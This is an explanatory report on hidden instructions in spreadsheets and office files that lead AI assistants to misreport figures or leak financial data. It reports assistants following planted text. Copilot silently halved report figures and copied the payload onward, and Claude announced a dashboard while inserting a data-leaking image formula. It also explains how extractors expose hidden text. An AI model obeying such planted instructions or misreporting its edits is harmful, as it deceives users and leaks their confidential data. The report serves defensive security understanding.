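# Hidden instructions in spreadsheets and office files that distort AI analysis of financial data

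## What is a prompt injection in a spreadsheet?

A prompt injection in a spreadsheet is text that someone puts in a workbook and another person's AI assistant follows as if that person had typed it. The assistant is a product built on a language model, a program that continues the text it is given. Several companies now offer assistants inside Excel and Google Sheets, and finance staff use them to summarise, check and edit files, including files from outside their own company.

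Suppose an analyst at a food company is estimating next year's packaging costs. A supplier sends her a workbook with its prices and the expected volumes. She opens it in Excel and asks the assistant in the side panel what the contract will cost. The right answer, with surcharges, is $4.2 million. But someone at the supplier has written a note in white type on a white background, far to the right of the price table, asking any AI system that reads the sheet to leave the surcharges out of its totals. The analyst does not see the note, but the assistant receives it along with the rest of the sheet and answers $3.8 million. She copies that number into her forecast.

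The case is invented, but at least one vendor warns its customers about a very similar risk. In its help page *Use Claude for Excel*, Anthropic tells customers to use its spreadsheet assistant only with trusted spreadsheets and to avoid sources such as vendor files, downloaded templates, collaborative documents and data imports. In its own testing, the company found "edge scenarios" in which an attacker could get the assistant to alter critical data such as financial records. It gives no figure for how often this worked.

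### Why a model confuses data with orders

When the analyst sends her question, the model receives it and the workbook's contents as one text. In a July 2025 account of its defences, Microsoft says that software usually joins outside text to the user's request and gives the model the combined text as its input. If the assistant fetches cells with a tool, the tool's results can also contain planted instructions. Developers have trained these models to act on requests in ordinary language, so a sentence from the supplier that reads like a request can have the same effect as one from the analyst. The software can label the file's contents as data, but the labels are part of the same input text. They make the model less likely to follow planted instructions but don't guarantee that it won't.

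Security engineers often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a fragment of SQL, the language of database commands, into a form field, and a badly written program passes it to the database, which runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's entry separately so that the database engine never treats the entry as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent. A database engine handles commands and data differently, but a model only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. He thinks it quite possible that developers will never completely fix the vulnerability.

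David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. An applicant hides a sentence in the CV asking for approval, and the model approves it. An analyst faces the same problem when a supplier's file hides an instruction that changes a cost total. David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with wide permissions that someone with fewer permissions exploits. The supplier cannot edit the analyst's forecast, and she would not take its word for the total, but the assistant has her permission to work on her files and she trusts its output.

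Workbooks are full of notes that a careful reader should act on, such as "amounts are in thousands", "this column excludes tax" or "use the March exchange rate". An assistant that ignored everything in a file that looks like an instruction would miss these notes and get the figures wrong too. These notes differ from the supplier's in who wrote them and why, and the text itself may not show either.

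Some workbooks now carry guidance for the assistant by design. Microsoft's *Copilot in Excel built for the era of frontier finance* (2026) announced "workbook rules", a team's conventions for structure, naming and formulas, which are recorded on a sheet inside the workbook and so travel with the file. Microsoft presents the feature as a way to keep work consistent, and such conventions are harmless enough, but where the feature is in use, a workbook can't be assumed to contain only data.

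### Origin of the term

The software developer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in September 2022, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, a day after Riley Goodside posted examples of the attack. Goodside had asked GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an instruction to print a taunt instead of translating, and GPT-3 printed the taunt even when Goodside warned it that the text might contain such a trick. Willison compared the attack to SQL injection because developers were building products by adding a stranger's text to a prompt they had written in advance.

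Willison at first hoped for a similar fix, an interface with one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already had both slots, and injections through the data slot still worked. Within days, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to prevent SQL injection but had no reliable way to prevent prompt injection. In April 2023 he added to his original post that separate slots looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to build with the current design of language models. David C made much the same argument more than two years later.

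Goodside typed his trick into the model himself, which made it a direct prompt injection. In a direct injection, the attacker is the person using the system, and the victim is usually whoever runs it. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker never interacts with the assistant, but leaves instructions in content that another person's assistant may later read.

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They planted instructions in material that an application would fetch, and tried this on code-completion tools, applications they had built themselves, and Bing's chat service, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. They found that the Bing sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read whatever page the user had open, followed instructions on the page that the user could not see. The attacker did not have to script every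 step, because the model could work out the details when given a goal.

Most of the threats that Greshake and colleagues listed, such as data theft, fraud and malware, are familiar from other kinds of computer crime. They also listed "manipulated content", in which the model gives the user an arbitrarily wrong summary of a document. They expected this danger to be greater when the answer is hard to check, for instance with a very long document, and a financial model with thirty tabs is surely hard to check too. Their demonstrations were individual examples on the models of early 2023, so they show that the mechanism exists but give little indication of how often it would work on a current product.

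In *How Microsoft Defender helps security teams detect prompt injection attacks*, Nakibly (2025) gives Microsoft's names for the two forms. The direct form is a user prompt injection attack (UPIA), and the indirect form is a cross-prompt injection attack (XPIA). Her example of an XPIA is a file with hidden instructions on SharePoint, Microsoft's service for sharing documents inside an organisation.

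### Assistants that work inside spreadsheets

Corporate finance teams do much of their work in spreadsheets. CFO Dive reported that in a survey by the Association for Financial Professionals, 96% of planning and analysis staff used spreadsheets for planning, and 93% used them for reporting on a daily or weekly basis. Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now all have an AI assistant that works inside the spreadsheet.

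Microsoft's Copilot in Excel opens by default in a mode that lets it edit the workbook directly, according to Microsoft's *Get started with Copilot in Excel*. Users can switch to a mode where it proposes a plan first or one where it only answers questions. It can also search the web and import data from other workbooks. Agent Mode, in which Copilot plans a task and carries it out in the workbook, reached Excel for the web in December 2025 and Excel for Windows in January 2026, according to *Agent Mode in Excel is now generally available on desktop* (tmobrien, 2026) on Microsoft's Excel blog. Microsoft's *What's New in Excel (November 2026)* (2026) announced accounting skills for customers in an early-access programme, which let Copilot reconcile accounts, draft journal entries and prepare reports that explain results against plan. The same update lets people ask Copilot about read-only workbooks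 that others have shared with them.

Anthropic's Claude for Excel is an add-in for paying subscribers. It answers questions with links to the cells it used, changes a model's assumptions while keeping the formulas intact, and builds models from a description. In its product documentation, *Use Claude for Excel*, Anthropic says that users must confirm risky operations before they run, and advises against relying on the add-in for audit-critical calculations without verifying them.

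OpenAI launched its Excel add-in in March 2026. By May, versions for Excel and Google Sheets were available on every ChatGPT plan, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Excel and new financial data integrations* (2026). The add-in asks permission before it changes a workbook. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets* lists making sense of an unfamiliar spreadsheet among its recommended uses, as the analyst was doing with her supplier's file.

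Google's Gemini in Sheets has been able to build and edit entire spreadsheets since April 2026. It can draw on the user's files, emails and chats as well as the web, and it shows a plan for approval before it builds (Google, 2026). The first release worked only in English in the United States. Google added 28 more languages that June (*Expanded language support for building and editing spreadsheets with Gemini*, 2026).

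The approval steps in these products guard against unwanted changes to a file. They would not have been triggered in the analyst's case, because the assistant gave a wrong answer without changing anything. The products also overlap, since Copilot users can choose between OpenAI's models and Anthropic's. A weakness in one company's model could therefore affect another company's spreadsheet software.

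### How this differs from macros

For decades, attackers have used macros, which are small programs stored in a workbook, to run their own code on the computers of people who open the file. Software makers and IT departments responded by restricting macros. Windows tags files from the internet with the Mark of the Web, and Office blocks macros in files that carry this tag. A company can also permit only macros with a trusted signature.

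None of this helps with prompt injection, as PromptArmor's *AI in Excel and Google Sheets* explains, because the payload (the text an attacker plants to steer the assistant) is not code. PromptArmor is a security vendor and stands to gain from alarm, but its reasoning here is easy to check. Macro controls look for programs and signatures, but the supplier's note is a sentence in a cell. An ordinary .xlsx workbook can hold that note even though it cannot hold macros, so it doesn't matter that Claude for Excel does not support macros, or that ChatGPT's support for them may be incomplete.

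Planting text is also easier than planting a macro. It takes no programming, and anyone who can edit the workbook can do it at any time, even if someone else created the file. Sometimes the attacker does not need access to the workbook. PromptArmor points to exports from customer databases and ticketing systems, where outsiders can type into free-text fields, and to services that turn incoming emails into spreadsheet rows. A customer's comment can therefore end up in a workbook that a trusted colleague shares.

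In one respect, a macro is more reliable for an attacker than planted text, because once it runs, it executes the code as written. Planted text has no effect until someone uses an AI assistant on the file, and even then the model may not follow it.

### Misreported figures and leaked data

The analyst got the false $3.8 million figure because the assistant followed a planted instruction and misreported the figures. The number appeared in a chat answer, but with permission to edit, the assistant could also have written it into a cell, where other formulas would use it.

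She could have received the same wrong number from a file with no instructions in it. The supplier's workbook might contain a hidden sheet with last year's lower prices, which the assistant uses for its total, or the assistant might read the right sheet but mistake one column for another. The supplier may have left the old prices there to deceive her, or may simply have forgotten them. None of this is prompt injection, because the assistant is using outdated or misread data rather than following an instruction in the file. A filter that searches files for suspicious commands will therefore find nothing.

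A planted instruction can also make the assistant send confidential data to an outsider, which security writers call data exfiltration. Microsoft describes it as one of the most widely reported effects of indirect prompt injection. PromptArmor has documented leaks of financial data through Claude for Excel and through a spreadsheet product from Ramp.

False figures have had less attention than leaks, perhaps partly because of how vendors classify reported injections. Microsoft counts an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as data exfiltration or actions the user did not intend. A wrong total is not obviously either of those, though it could cost the analyst's company an unbudgeted $400,000. This report is about wrong totals, whether they come from an instruction in the file or only from the data. Leaks are relevant mainly as evidence that assistants follow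 instructions they find in a workbook.

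## What does the assistant read when it opens an office file?

When someone opens a workbook, Excel displays the file's contents as a grid. A language model usually receives text that a separate program, the extractor, has taken from the same file. Excel and the extractor follow different rules about what to show, which is how the supplier's white note could reach the assistant but not the analyst.

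### Inside an .xlsx file

Excel saves workbooks in Office Open XML (OOXML), a family of formats that also includes Word's .docx and PowerPoint's .pptx. An .xlsx file is a ZIP archive. If the analyst changed the extension of the supplier's file to .zip, she could open it and find folders of XML files, called parts. XML is a text format that labels each piece of data with a tag. Small relationship files record how the parts connect.

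Each worksheet has its own part, which contains its cells, numbers and formulas. Excel normally keeps the text of cells in a separate list called shared strings, and the cell holds only the number of an entry in that list. Fonts, colours and number formats are in a styles part, which cells also refer to by number. Comments have their own part. The workbook part lists the sheets, marks the hidden ones and holds the defined names, which are labels such as "TaxRate" that formulas can use instead of a cell address. The title, author and other document properties are in a separate folder.

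The archive therefore stores the words of the supplier's note in the shared strings, their position in the worksheet part, and their white colour in the styles. A program that looks up the words but not the colour reads the note as ordinary text.

Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, calls any place in a file that can hold text a "channel". The OOXML standard runs to more than 5,000 pages and allows many channels besides cells and paragraphs, including sheet names, formulas, text boxes, image descriptions and shape names.

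### From the archive to the model

In Li's account, extraction involves three decisions. The first is selection, or which parts to read and whether to leave out what Excel hides. If the supplier's workbook contains a hidden sheet of last year's prices, an extractor that reads every worksheet part will include it. The second is interpretation, or whether to apply a cell's formatting or pass on the number stored in the file. A cell that shows 4.2%, for instance, normally contains 0.042. The third is serialization, or how to turn a two-dimensional page into a single run of text.

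The rows of a worksheet suggest an order for the text. The order is less clear on a PowerPoint slide, because each text box has coordinates but the standard defines no reading order. Li made a slide with four boxes in two rows and raised the right-hand box in each row slightly. A person would read the boxes as A, B, C, D, but only one of five extractors, Docling, returned them in that order. Two sorted them strictly by height and returned B, A, D, C. The other two followed the order in which the file lists the boxes and returned C, A, D, B.

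A file's ingestion path consists of the extractor, its version and its settings, and it differs from product to product. According to OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, the service extracts the text of Word and PowerPoint files but opens spreadsheets with Python code, so the model receives whatever the code returns. According to OpenAI's *File inputs*, the company's API, which other companies use to build their own products, instead reads up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a summary written by a model. Those rows would not include the supplier's surcharges if they were in row 1,200.

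A developer who tested OpenAI's Responses API reported that it seemed to add a file's text to the end of the user's message without giving the file name (OpenAI forum thread, *Responses API now has expanded file input types*).

Anthropic's assistant can also open a workbook in more than one way. The chat application accepts .xlsx files only from users who have switched on code execution, according to *Upload files to Claude*. The Excel add-in works on the workbook open in Excel and can read cells and formulas across several tabs, according to *Claude in Excel*. If the analyst asked both products about the same file, they might read different content.

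### Why not show the model a picture?

An assistant could avoid many of these differences by working from images of the pages. Neither the model nor the analyst would then see white text on a white background. But images take more processing. Li's tool, which renders a document in two different programs and has a vision model read the results, took about 12 seconds per document, while Microsoft's open-source converter, Markitdown, extracted the text in 63 milliseconds. Each additional page adds another image for the model to process, whereas text is compact and easy to search or split. A picture of a worksheet would also lack the formulas, which an analyst often needs to ask about.

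Vendors make an exception for PDFs. OpenAI's API gives the model both the text and the page images of a PDF, but from Word and PowerPoint files it takes only the text and leaves out images and charts. Claude's chat application also takes only the text from documents other than PDFs. OpenAI advises developers to convert a file to PDF if its charts matter. Converting the file would probably not remove the supplier's note, because white text generally stays in the PDF's text layer, which the API also extracts.

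### Stored, cached and displayed values

The model can also receive a number in a different form from the one on screen, even when nothing in the file is hidden. When someone types a number into a cell, the file keeps it as the stored value, and the number format determines the displayed value. A formula cell also has a cached value, which is the result a program saved beside the formula.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Editing Canvas*, give an example in which the cached and displayed values differ. An attacker has planted a cached value of 92,874 alongside a formula. Excel recalculates the formula when the file opens and shows 57,299, but an extractor that cannot calculate formulas returns 92,874. The file follows the standard and opens normally, and a reader who clicked on the cell would see an ordinary formula. All eight spreadsheet tools that Liu and colleagues tested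 returned the cached number, including LibreOffice, an office suite that can calculate formulas itself.

openpyxl, a popular Python library for reading workbooks, can load a file's formulas or its cached values, but not both at once. Anthropic's *XLSX*, a set of instructions for Claude's work on spreadsheets, therefore calls for loading a financial model twice, once for each. Claude would then have both 92,874 and its formula, but would notice the mismatch only if it calculated the formula's result. The instructions include a script that recalculates a workbook in LibreOffice, but mainly for use on files that Claude has written or changed.

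Cached values can mislead an assistant even when no one has attacked the file. When a program writes a workbook with openpyxl, the formulas have no cached results, so an extractor that reads cached results gets nothing from those cells until a spreadsheet application recalculates and saves the file. Nous Research, an AI developer, mentions this problem in the documentation for its agent's spreadsheet reader. When a formula draws on another workbook, the assistant rarely has access to that file, so it may have only the cached value, which may be months old.

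An add-in inside Excel works on a file that Excel has already opened, so a planted cache should be less dangerous there. This is an inference from how the add-ins work, since neither Li nor Liu and colleagues tested them.

Number formats cause the other kind of mismatch, between stored and displayed values. Li gave seven extractors a cell with a stored value of 1,000,000 and a format that makes Excel show it as $1,000. Six returned the stored number, and only Apache Tika, a general-purpose extractor, applied the format. Liu and colleagues tested Tika with formats that show fixed text or nothing, whatever the number in the cell, and it returned the stored value like every other tool. The results do not contradict each other, since Tika may well handle scaling but not the more unusual formats, and neither result establishes whether it applies number formats in general.

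### Two measurements of extractors

Li examined ten open-source extractors popular in AI software, including markitdown, openpyxl, Docling and Tika, to find which channels they read. Extractors' documentation seldom covers this. A plain search of their source code was not enough. For python-pptx, a library for PowerPoint files, a generic analysis found only two XML elements that the library could read, while an analysis adapted to how its programmers had written it found 179.

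An extractor may also be able to read an element without passing it on. Li therefore placed unique marker strings in different channels of test files, ran the extractors and searched their output for the markers. Li compared the results with the human view, which is what the Office application shows a reader by default.

In 31 channels, at least one extractor's output differed from what a person sees in the file, which Li calls an extraction divergence. In 19 of these channels, an extractor output text that a reader does not see. Ten of those were in PowerPoint and five were in Excel. In the other 12, an extractor dropped visible text. Eight of those were in Word and three were in Excel.

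The dropped text could matter a good deal in a financial report. Two of the Word extractors, python-docx and Unstructured, each left out six visible channels, including headers, footers, footnotes and text boxes. If a profit figure has a footnote excluding a business the company has sold, the model would get the figure without the exclusion. Several spreadsheet extractors dropped sheet names, chart text, page footers, and page headers, which often contain labels such as "draft" or "in thousands".

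Liu and colleagues started from the OOXML standard instead of the extractors. They had a language model list every construction in the standard that might lead Office and an extractor to show different content, which gave 639 candidates. They built test files for 542 of them, each with a harmless string for Office to show and a planted string. In 163 files, Office showed only the harmless string and at least one of 13 extraction tools returned the planted one. Many of these files repeated another file's trick or fell outside the scope of the study, which left 21 distinct mechanisms: 12 in Excel, eight in Word and one in PowerPoint.

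The two papers' totals cannot be added or compared directly. Li counts visible text that goes missing, which Liu and colleagues do not. Liu and colleagues also leave out speaker notes, because people can read them in PowerPoint's notes area, and white or tiny text, because Office technically draws it on the page. A different definition of what a reader sees would change both counts.

Liu and colleagues found that spreadsheet tools pass on much the same hidden text. Every tool that could read .xlsx files passed on the planted text for five of the 12 Excel mechanisms, and the three dedicated spreadsheet libraries had seven mechanisms in common. The four dedicated Word tools had only one of eight in common. Spreadsheet tools overlap more because a workbook keeps hidden cells in the same list as visible ones, so a program that reads through the list picks up both unless its developers have added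 a check. Word scatters the equivalent text across tag attributes, alternative versions of a passage and separate text boxes, and each tool covers a different selection of these.

Switching to another spreadsheet extractor would therefore give a company little protection, although a switch could make a large difference for Word files. Choosing the tool that exposes the least would also be a mistake. Python-docx exposed only one of the eight Word mechanisms, but it also drops headers and footnotes. Markitdown and Tika read much more, and exposed 17 and 16 of the 21 mechanisms.

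### Lost colour and highlighting

Even when an extractor passes on all the words, it may drop their formatting. Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads*, asked a model to list the requirements that were marked in red or with a highlighter in 76 policy documents. They scored its answers from 0 to 1, penalising both missed requirements and wrong ones. The model scored 0.69 with a converter they had written to keep the formatting, and 0.15 with Docling, which dropped it. With Docling's text, the model guessed which requirements were marked instead of saying that it couldn't tell.

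These were Word files, and the effect may be larger or smaller in workbooks. But colour has a conventional meaning in financial models. Anthropic's instructions for Claude prescribe blue for typed-in figures, black for formulas, and red for links to other files. A reviewer who sees a blue number in a row of black ones knows that someone may have overwritten a formula. An AI model that receives only the text can't see the colours, so it misses this clue and can't tell that the supplier's note is white.

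### Channels that a reader does not see

*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) reports that the most common way to hide text is to match it to the background. It also describes tiny type and text placed outside the page. With all three methods, the words remain when software exports the document as text. The table lists these methods alongside other channels that Office hides or shows only on request. Where the table gives a count, it is the number of tools that passed on the planted text in tests by Liu and colleagues, out of those that could read the format.

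| Channel | What the reader sees by default | What extractors do with it |
|---|---|---|
| White or tiny text | Apparently empty space, or a speck | The words survive export (Murray); markitdown passed on white text (Li) |
| Hidden sheet | No tab, but Excel lists the sheet under "Unhide" | 6 of 8 tools |
| "Very hidden" sheet | No tab and no entry under "Unhide" | 6 of 8 tools |
| Hidden rows (filtered or collapsed) | A gap in the row numbers | 7 of 8 tools |
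| Hidden column | A gap in the column letters | 8 of 8 tools |
| Value underneath a merged cell | Only the merged cell's own value | 6 of 8 tools |
| Cell comment | A small marker in the corner of the cell | Some pass it on (Li); others only on request (Nous Research) |
| Defined name | Nothing on the sheet; Excel lists names in a separate window | Some spreadsheet extractors pass it on (Li) |
| Image description | The image without its description | 2 of 9 Word tools; markitdown also does so for PowerPoint (Li) |
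| Text with Word's hidden attribute | Nothing | 9 of 9 tools |
| Speaker notes | Nothing during a slide show | Markitdown and others pass them on (Li) |
| Document properties | Nothing on the page; Office shows them under "File" | Varies, with little testing |

Most of these channels have ordinary uses. Companies put lookup tables on hidden sheets, and screen readers read image descriptions aloud to blind people. An extractor that passes this content to the model may be working as its developers intended. But the text usually arrives without a label showing where it came from, so a hidden row looks the same to the model as any other row.

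Text marked with Word's hidden attribute can also alter a visible word during extraction. Word often splits a single word into several fragments during editing, and all six Word extractors in Li's test joined neighbouring fragments without a space, which is normally correct. But if one fragment is hidden and the extractor includes it, the model can receive a word that doesn't appear on the page. In Li's example, a hidden "un" turned "authorized" into "unauthorized".

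### Titles, authors and other properties

Document properties would be a convenient place for hidden instructions because few people look at them, but it is less clear whether they reach a model. Zhao and colleagues report that a program that reads through the body of a Word file misses the properties, because they are in another part of the archive. Their own converter missed them at first, along with headers and footnotes, and they noticed only when they ran it on a benchmark that someone else had written.

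Some extractors can return a file's properties. Docx2python, one of the ten that Li tested, does so, according to its developers. Openpyxl lets a program read a workbook's title and author, so an assistant that writes its own Python code could retrieve them. ChatGPT can evidently read some properties, since OpenAI's *File Uploads FAQ* suggests asking it to extract a document's author and creation date, but this does not show that ChatGPT reads them when a user asks for a total. The developer in the forum thread found no sign that the model received a file's metadata through the API.

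*The Hidden Threat in Plain Text* (Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of hidden text in document loaders, the programs that take in files for AI search systems, does not settle the matter either. Its 19 techniques succeeded in 74.4% of 357 scenarios across five loaders, using Word, HTML and PDF files but no spreadsheets. The 74.4% is also unlikely to include document properties, because Pajola, a member of the team, lists inserting text into metadata as a placeholder that does not work yet in *PhantomText Toolkit*, the published software behind the experiments. None of the 21 mechanisms that Liu and colleagues confirmed is a document property either.

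Custom properties are fields that a company adds to a file itself, such as a client number or an approval status. No one seems to have published a test of whether any of the major assistants read them. A cautious reader would assume that an assistant that runs code can read them, and that one that receives only extracted text often does not.

### Versions and settings

The text a model reads may depend on the extractor's version, output format and reading mode, as well as on which extractor is used. Liu and colleagues compared two releases of pandoc, a document converter, on Word files with a text box outside the page. Version 3.8.3 missed the text every time, while version 3.10 returned it every time. Pandoc also leaves out the address behind a link when it writes plain text, but includes it when it writes Markdown, a simple text format that developers often choose for language models. Similarly,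 openpyxl ordinarily ignores values underneath a merged cell, but returns them in the mode that programmers use for very large sheets.

Anthropic says Claude's chat application uses openpyxl for Excel, pandoc for Word and markitdown for PowerPoint, but it has not published the versions or settings. Using these same tools, three Claude models of different capability reported planted content from the same 16 of the 21 mechanisms, so a more capable model gave no protection. OpenAI's help pages mention Python for spreadsheets but do not name a library.

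Companies that build their own assistants often reuse an ingestion path from open-source software. Liu and colleagues traced the default path in 16 popular projects and found that they relied on a handful of extractors. Six projects, including the widely used LangChain and LlamaIndex, read workbooks through pandas, a Python data analysis library that in turn uses openpyxl. Four others used markitdown. The developers of such an assistant may never have chosen an extractor, and if they install an update that reads more of each file, previously excluded hidden text can enter the model's input.

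## Have AI assistants obeyed instructions hidden in office files?

Researchers have made commercial assistants from several companies follow instructions hidden in office files, although a model that receives hidden text does not necessarily act on it. In two cases a spreadsheet assistant leaked a company's financial data, and in another an assistant put false figures in a financial report.

### A quarterly report with halved figures

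The false figures came from Copilot in Word, Microsoft's assistant for drafting and editing documents. Håkon Måløy (2026) disclosed the attack on 28 July in *Context Collapse, Part 3*, a post in a series on how outside content can influence Copilot. Måløy is a Norwegian data scientist with a doctorate in applied machine learning.

The attack starts with a Word document that contains instructions in white, eight-point type. The attacker has to get the document to the victim but doesn't need access to their Microsoft account. Topfer explains in *Hidden instructions in the document* (2026) that when the victim uses the document as source material, Copilot removes colours and font sizes before passing the text to the model.

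TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* reports that Måløy's payload told Copilot to halve every financial figure in the quarterly report it was drafting. It also told Copilot to copy the payload into the new report and hide it there, and described this as source tracking and formatting for readability. Copilot halved the figures and added the instructions to the report in white eight-point type, without mentioning either change to the user.

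Måløy illustrates the danger with an employee preparing a financial report. She downloads a market analysis from a trusted website, unaware that someone has compromised the site. When she gives the analysis to Copilot as source material, Copilot alters her company's own figures. In the packaging example, the supplier's note distorted a total from the supplier's own price table. Here the instructions are in the market analysis, but the figures they change come from a different document. Checking the numbers in the market analysis wouldn't help the employee, because they may all be correct.

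Her finished report now also contains the hidden instructions. If a colleague uses it as a source for another report, Copilot may follow the instructions again and copy them into that report. Måløy demonstrated this second step without the original document present. The colleague has less reason to be suspicious than she had, since the file comes from inside the company. Any figures the second report takes from the first could be halved again.

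An assistant can follow hidden instructions in a file that the user never attached. In one demonstration, the user only asked Copilot to write a quarterly financial report. Copilot searched the user's OneDrive, Microsoft's cloud storage, found the affected document and followed its instructions. TechRadar reports that this can happen in Copilot's Work IQ mode, in which the assistant looks for relevant files itself. A rule against attaching outside files would not have protected this user, so the company would also have to control which files enter the storage that Copilot can search.

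Måløy calls the attack an "AI worm", after the computer worms that copy themselves from machine to machine, but this one needs people to spread it. Each step requires someone to draft or edit with Copilot while an affected file is among its sources, as The Next Web points out in *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*. How far the payload spreads therefore depends on how often people reuse each other's documents. It may spread easily through quarterly reports, because staff often start from the previous quarter's report.

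Willison (2026) notes in *AI Worming through Word* that people already use hidden white text in job applications, but says Måløy's worm is the first example he has seen that is designed to copy itself. Måløy cites an earlier project, Morris II, in which researchers got a prompt to replicate itself among AI email assistants. He claims only that his is among the first public demonstrations of such a worm spreading through documents in a mainstream office suite.

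The copying also makes a false figure harder to trace. If an auditor found a wrong number in the third report of a chain, and then the hidden text that caused it, the text would seem to come from the colleague who wrote the second report. Måløy suggests that documents written with AI should carry a record of their sources and the model's edits. This would not prevent an injection, but it would let the auditor follow the chain back to the market analysis.

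### Two fixes in 144 days

Måløy reported the attack to Microsoft on 6 March 2026 and included videos and the exact payloads. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March. On 3 April it released a new version of the editing feature, called "Edit with Copilot". Måløy verified on 9 April that this version resisted his original wording.

That same day he changed the payload's task to manipulating financial figures. The new version got past Microsoft's first fix and produced the falsified report. Microsoft opened a second case and later asked him to delay publication until 15 July.

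On 14 July, Microsoft deployed its second fix, an upgrade of the model behind Copilot to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The next day, Måløy reproduced the attack, including the copying, on GPT-5.6, then the latest model. He offered Microsoft two more weeks, and the attack still worked when he published on 28 July. He had originally allowed 90 days but waited 144.

In a passage quoted in jmason.ie's *AI Worming through Word* (2026), Måløy says that each fix blocked the payloads he had reported, so he had to alter them before they would work again. But the extra work seems to have been modest, since he had a working variation on the day he verified the first fix and on the day after the second one went live.

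Microsoft told The Register, a technology news site, that it had "addressed the findings reported by the researcher". It said it blocks malicious instructions at several points, and it encouraged customers to install updates, treat content from unknown sources with caution and review what the AI produces. Måløy says the vulnerability remains open. Both statements could be true if Microsoft means the payloads he submitted and Måløy means the broader problem that instructions in a source document can influence what Copilot writes. Microsoft gave no date for a complete fix, and neither side seems to have announced one since July. Copilot may well have changed since then, so the July payload might fail today, but a reworded one might still work.

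Microsoft has been more explicit about the risk with software developers than with ordinary users. Topfer compares its guidance for people who design AI systems with its public information card for Microsoft 365 Copilot, updated on 9 July. In the guidance, Microsoft tells designers to "assume indirect prompt injection will happen". In the card, it asks users to review the answers and warns them about mistakes, bias and unsupported claims. The card lists indirect attacks among the risks Microsoft evaluates, but its section on limitations does not mention that a source document might contain instructions. A user who follows the card's advice could notice that a figure is half what it should be, but she would have no particular reason to look for a paragraph in white text in the report. She might correct the figure and pass the hidden instructions on.

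Companies that track security flaws through official listings may also have missed the attack. As of early August, Topfer knew of no entry for it in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities that many security teams monitor. A separate flaw that Måløy found in Copilot for Outlook did receive an entry.

### How far the Word demonstration can be trusted

Måløy published a description of the attack but withheld the payload. He reasoned that silence would not have made companies any safer, because they cannot protect themselves from a risk they don't know about. Without the payload, however, other researchers cannot easily check his results. According to Topfer, by 3 August no one had independently reproduced the attack or reported criminals using it.

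The basic behaviour is still hard to doubt, because Microsoft confirmed it and changed its product twice in response. The confirmation came nine days before Måløy first reported the version that manipulates financial figures. The public evidence for that version, and for the payloads that worked after each fix, is Måløy's own account and screenshots, although Microsoft does not dispute them in its statement.

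Måløy's demonstration also covered only two steps, from the attacker's document to a report and from that report to another. A longer chain is plausible, since the second report contains the same kind of payload as the first, but a model that rewrites text at every step could garble or drop the payload. All of his tests used Copilot in Word. Copilot in Excel may read files differently, and these results do not establish whether it would follow the same instructions.

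A screenshot of a successful attack doesn't show whether Copilot obeys such a payload nearly every time or only occasionally. The wording probably matters a good deal. Måløy disguised part of his payload as routine formatting rules, while blatant instructions were noticed in a test by the online magazine ShiftMag. Newer models may also be better at spotting disguised instructions, though Måløy doubts that any model can reliably screen text it has to read first. Microsoft says it has more than 30 million paid Copilot seats, so even a payload that usually fails could affect many documents if attackers distributed it widely.

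### Leaks from financial models

The best-documented attacks on spreadsheet assistants aim to steal confidential data rather than distort analysis. PromptArmor's *CellShock* targeted Claude for Excel, which Anthropic was testing with a limited group of customers in November 2025.

The user in the demonstration is building a financial model with her company's revenue, costs and projections. She wants to compare the company's growth with its industry's, so she finds a table of industry statistics and copies it into a separate sheet. The table contains instructions in blue type on a blue background. They describe a nonexistent tool for turning spreadsheet data into pictures and explain how the assistant should use it when someone asks for a visualisation.

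She then asks Claude to summarise her model against the industry data and create a visualisation. Claude follows the hidden instructions and writes a formula using Excel's IMAGE function, which loads a picture from a web address. Claude uses the attacker's address and adds a summary of the confidential model to the end of it. When Excel requests the picture, the attacker's server records the full address, including revenue projections, cash flow growth and operating margins.

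Claude asked for permission before it edited the sheet, but the request was labelled as adding a visualisation, and the only detail given was that Claude wanted to set a range of cells. The user had just asked for a visualisation, so she had no reason to refuse. Claude then told her it had inserted a professional financial dashboard, but the cell held a white image one pixel wide.

In some runs, Claude accidentally removed the evidence after the data had leaked. It checked the cell before the picture had loaded, concluded that something had gone wrong, and put an ordinary chart in the same place.

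Excel has its own warnings for workbooks that connect to outside services, but none appeared. PromptArmor lists five situations in which Excel does not show them, including when the user created the workbook on her own computer. An analyst who copies a table into her own workbook as a precaution, to avoid working in a stranger's file, would also copy the hidden text and would lose a warning that the stranger's file might have triggered.

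Anthropic responded with a more detailed approval request, which shows a red warning with the full formula when an edit could contact an outside server, according to PromptArmor's *Ramp's Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials*. When PromptArmor tested the public version on 24 November, the warning did not always appear, and it did not reveal invisible characters, which could carry the stolen data. Anthropic had also introduced a new default model, Claude Opus 4.5, which PromptArmor found much more resistant, though not immune. The attack still succeeded with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which users could still select, so the risk depended partly on the user's choice of model.

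PromptArmor found a very similar weakness in Sheets AI, a spreadsheet assistant from the financial software company Ramp. The test scenario was almost the same, with a confidential model, an imported table of industry statistics and hidden text, this time white on white. The user asked only to compare the model with the statistics. Sheets AI inserted the attacker's formula without asking for approval, so the user could not stop the leak.

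PromptArmor reported the problem to Ramp on 19 February 2026 and followed up twice before Ramp confirmed receipt on 14 March. Ramp said the report had arrived while it was switching disclosure programmes. Two days later it told PromptArmor that it had resolved the issue, but did not describe the change.

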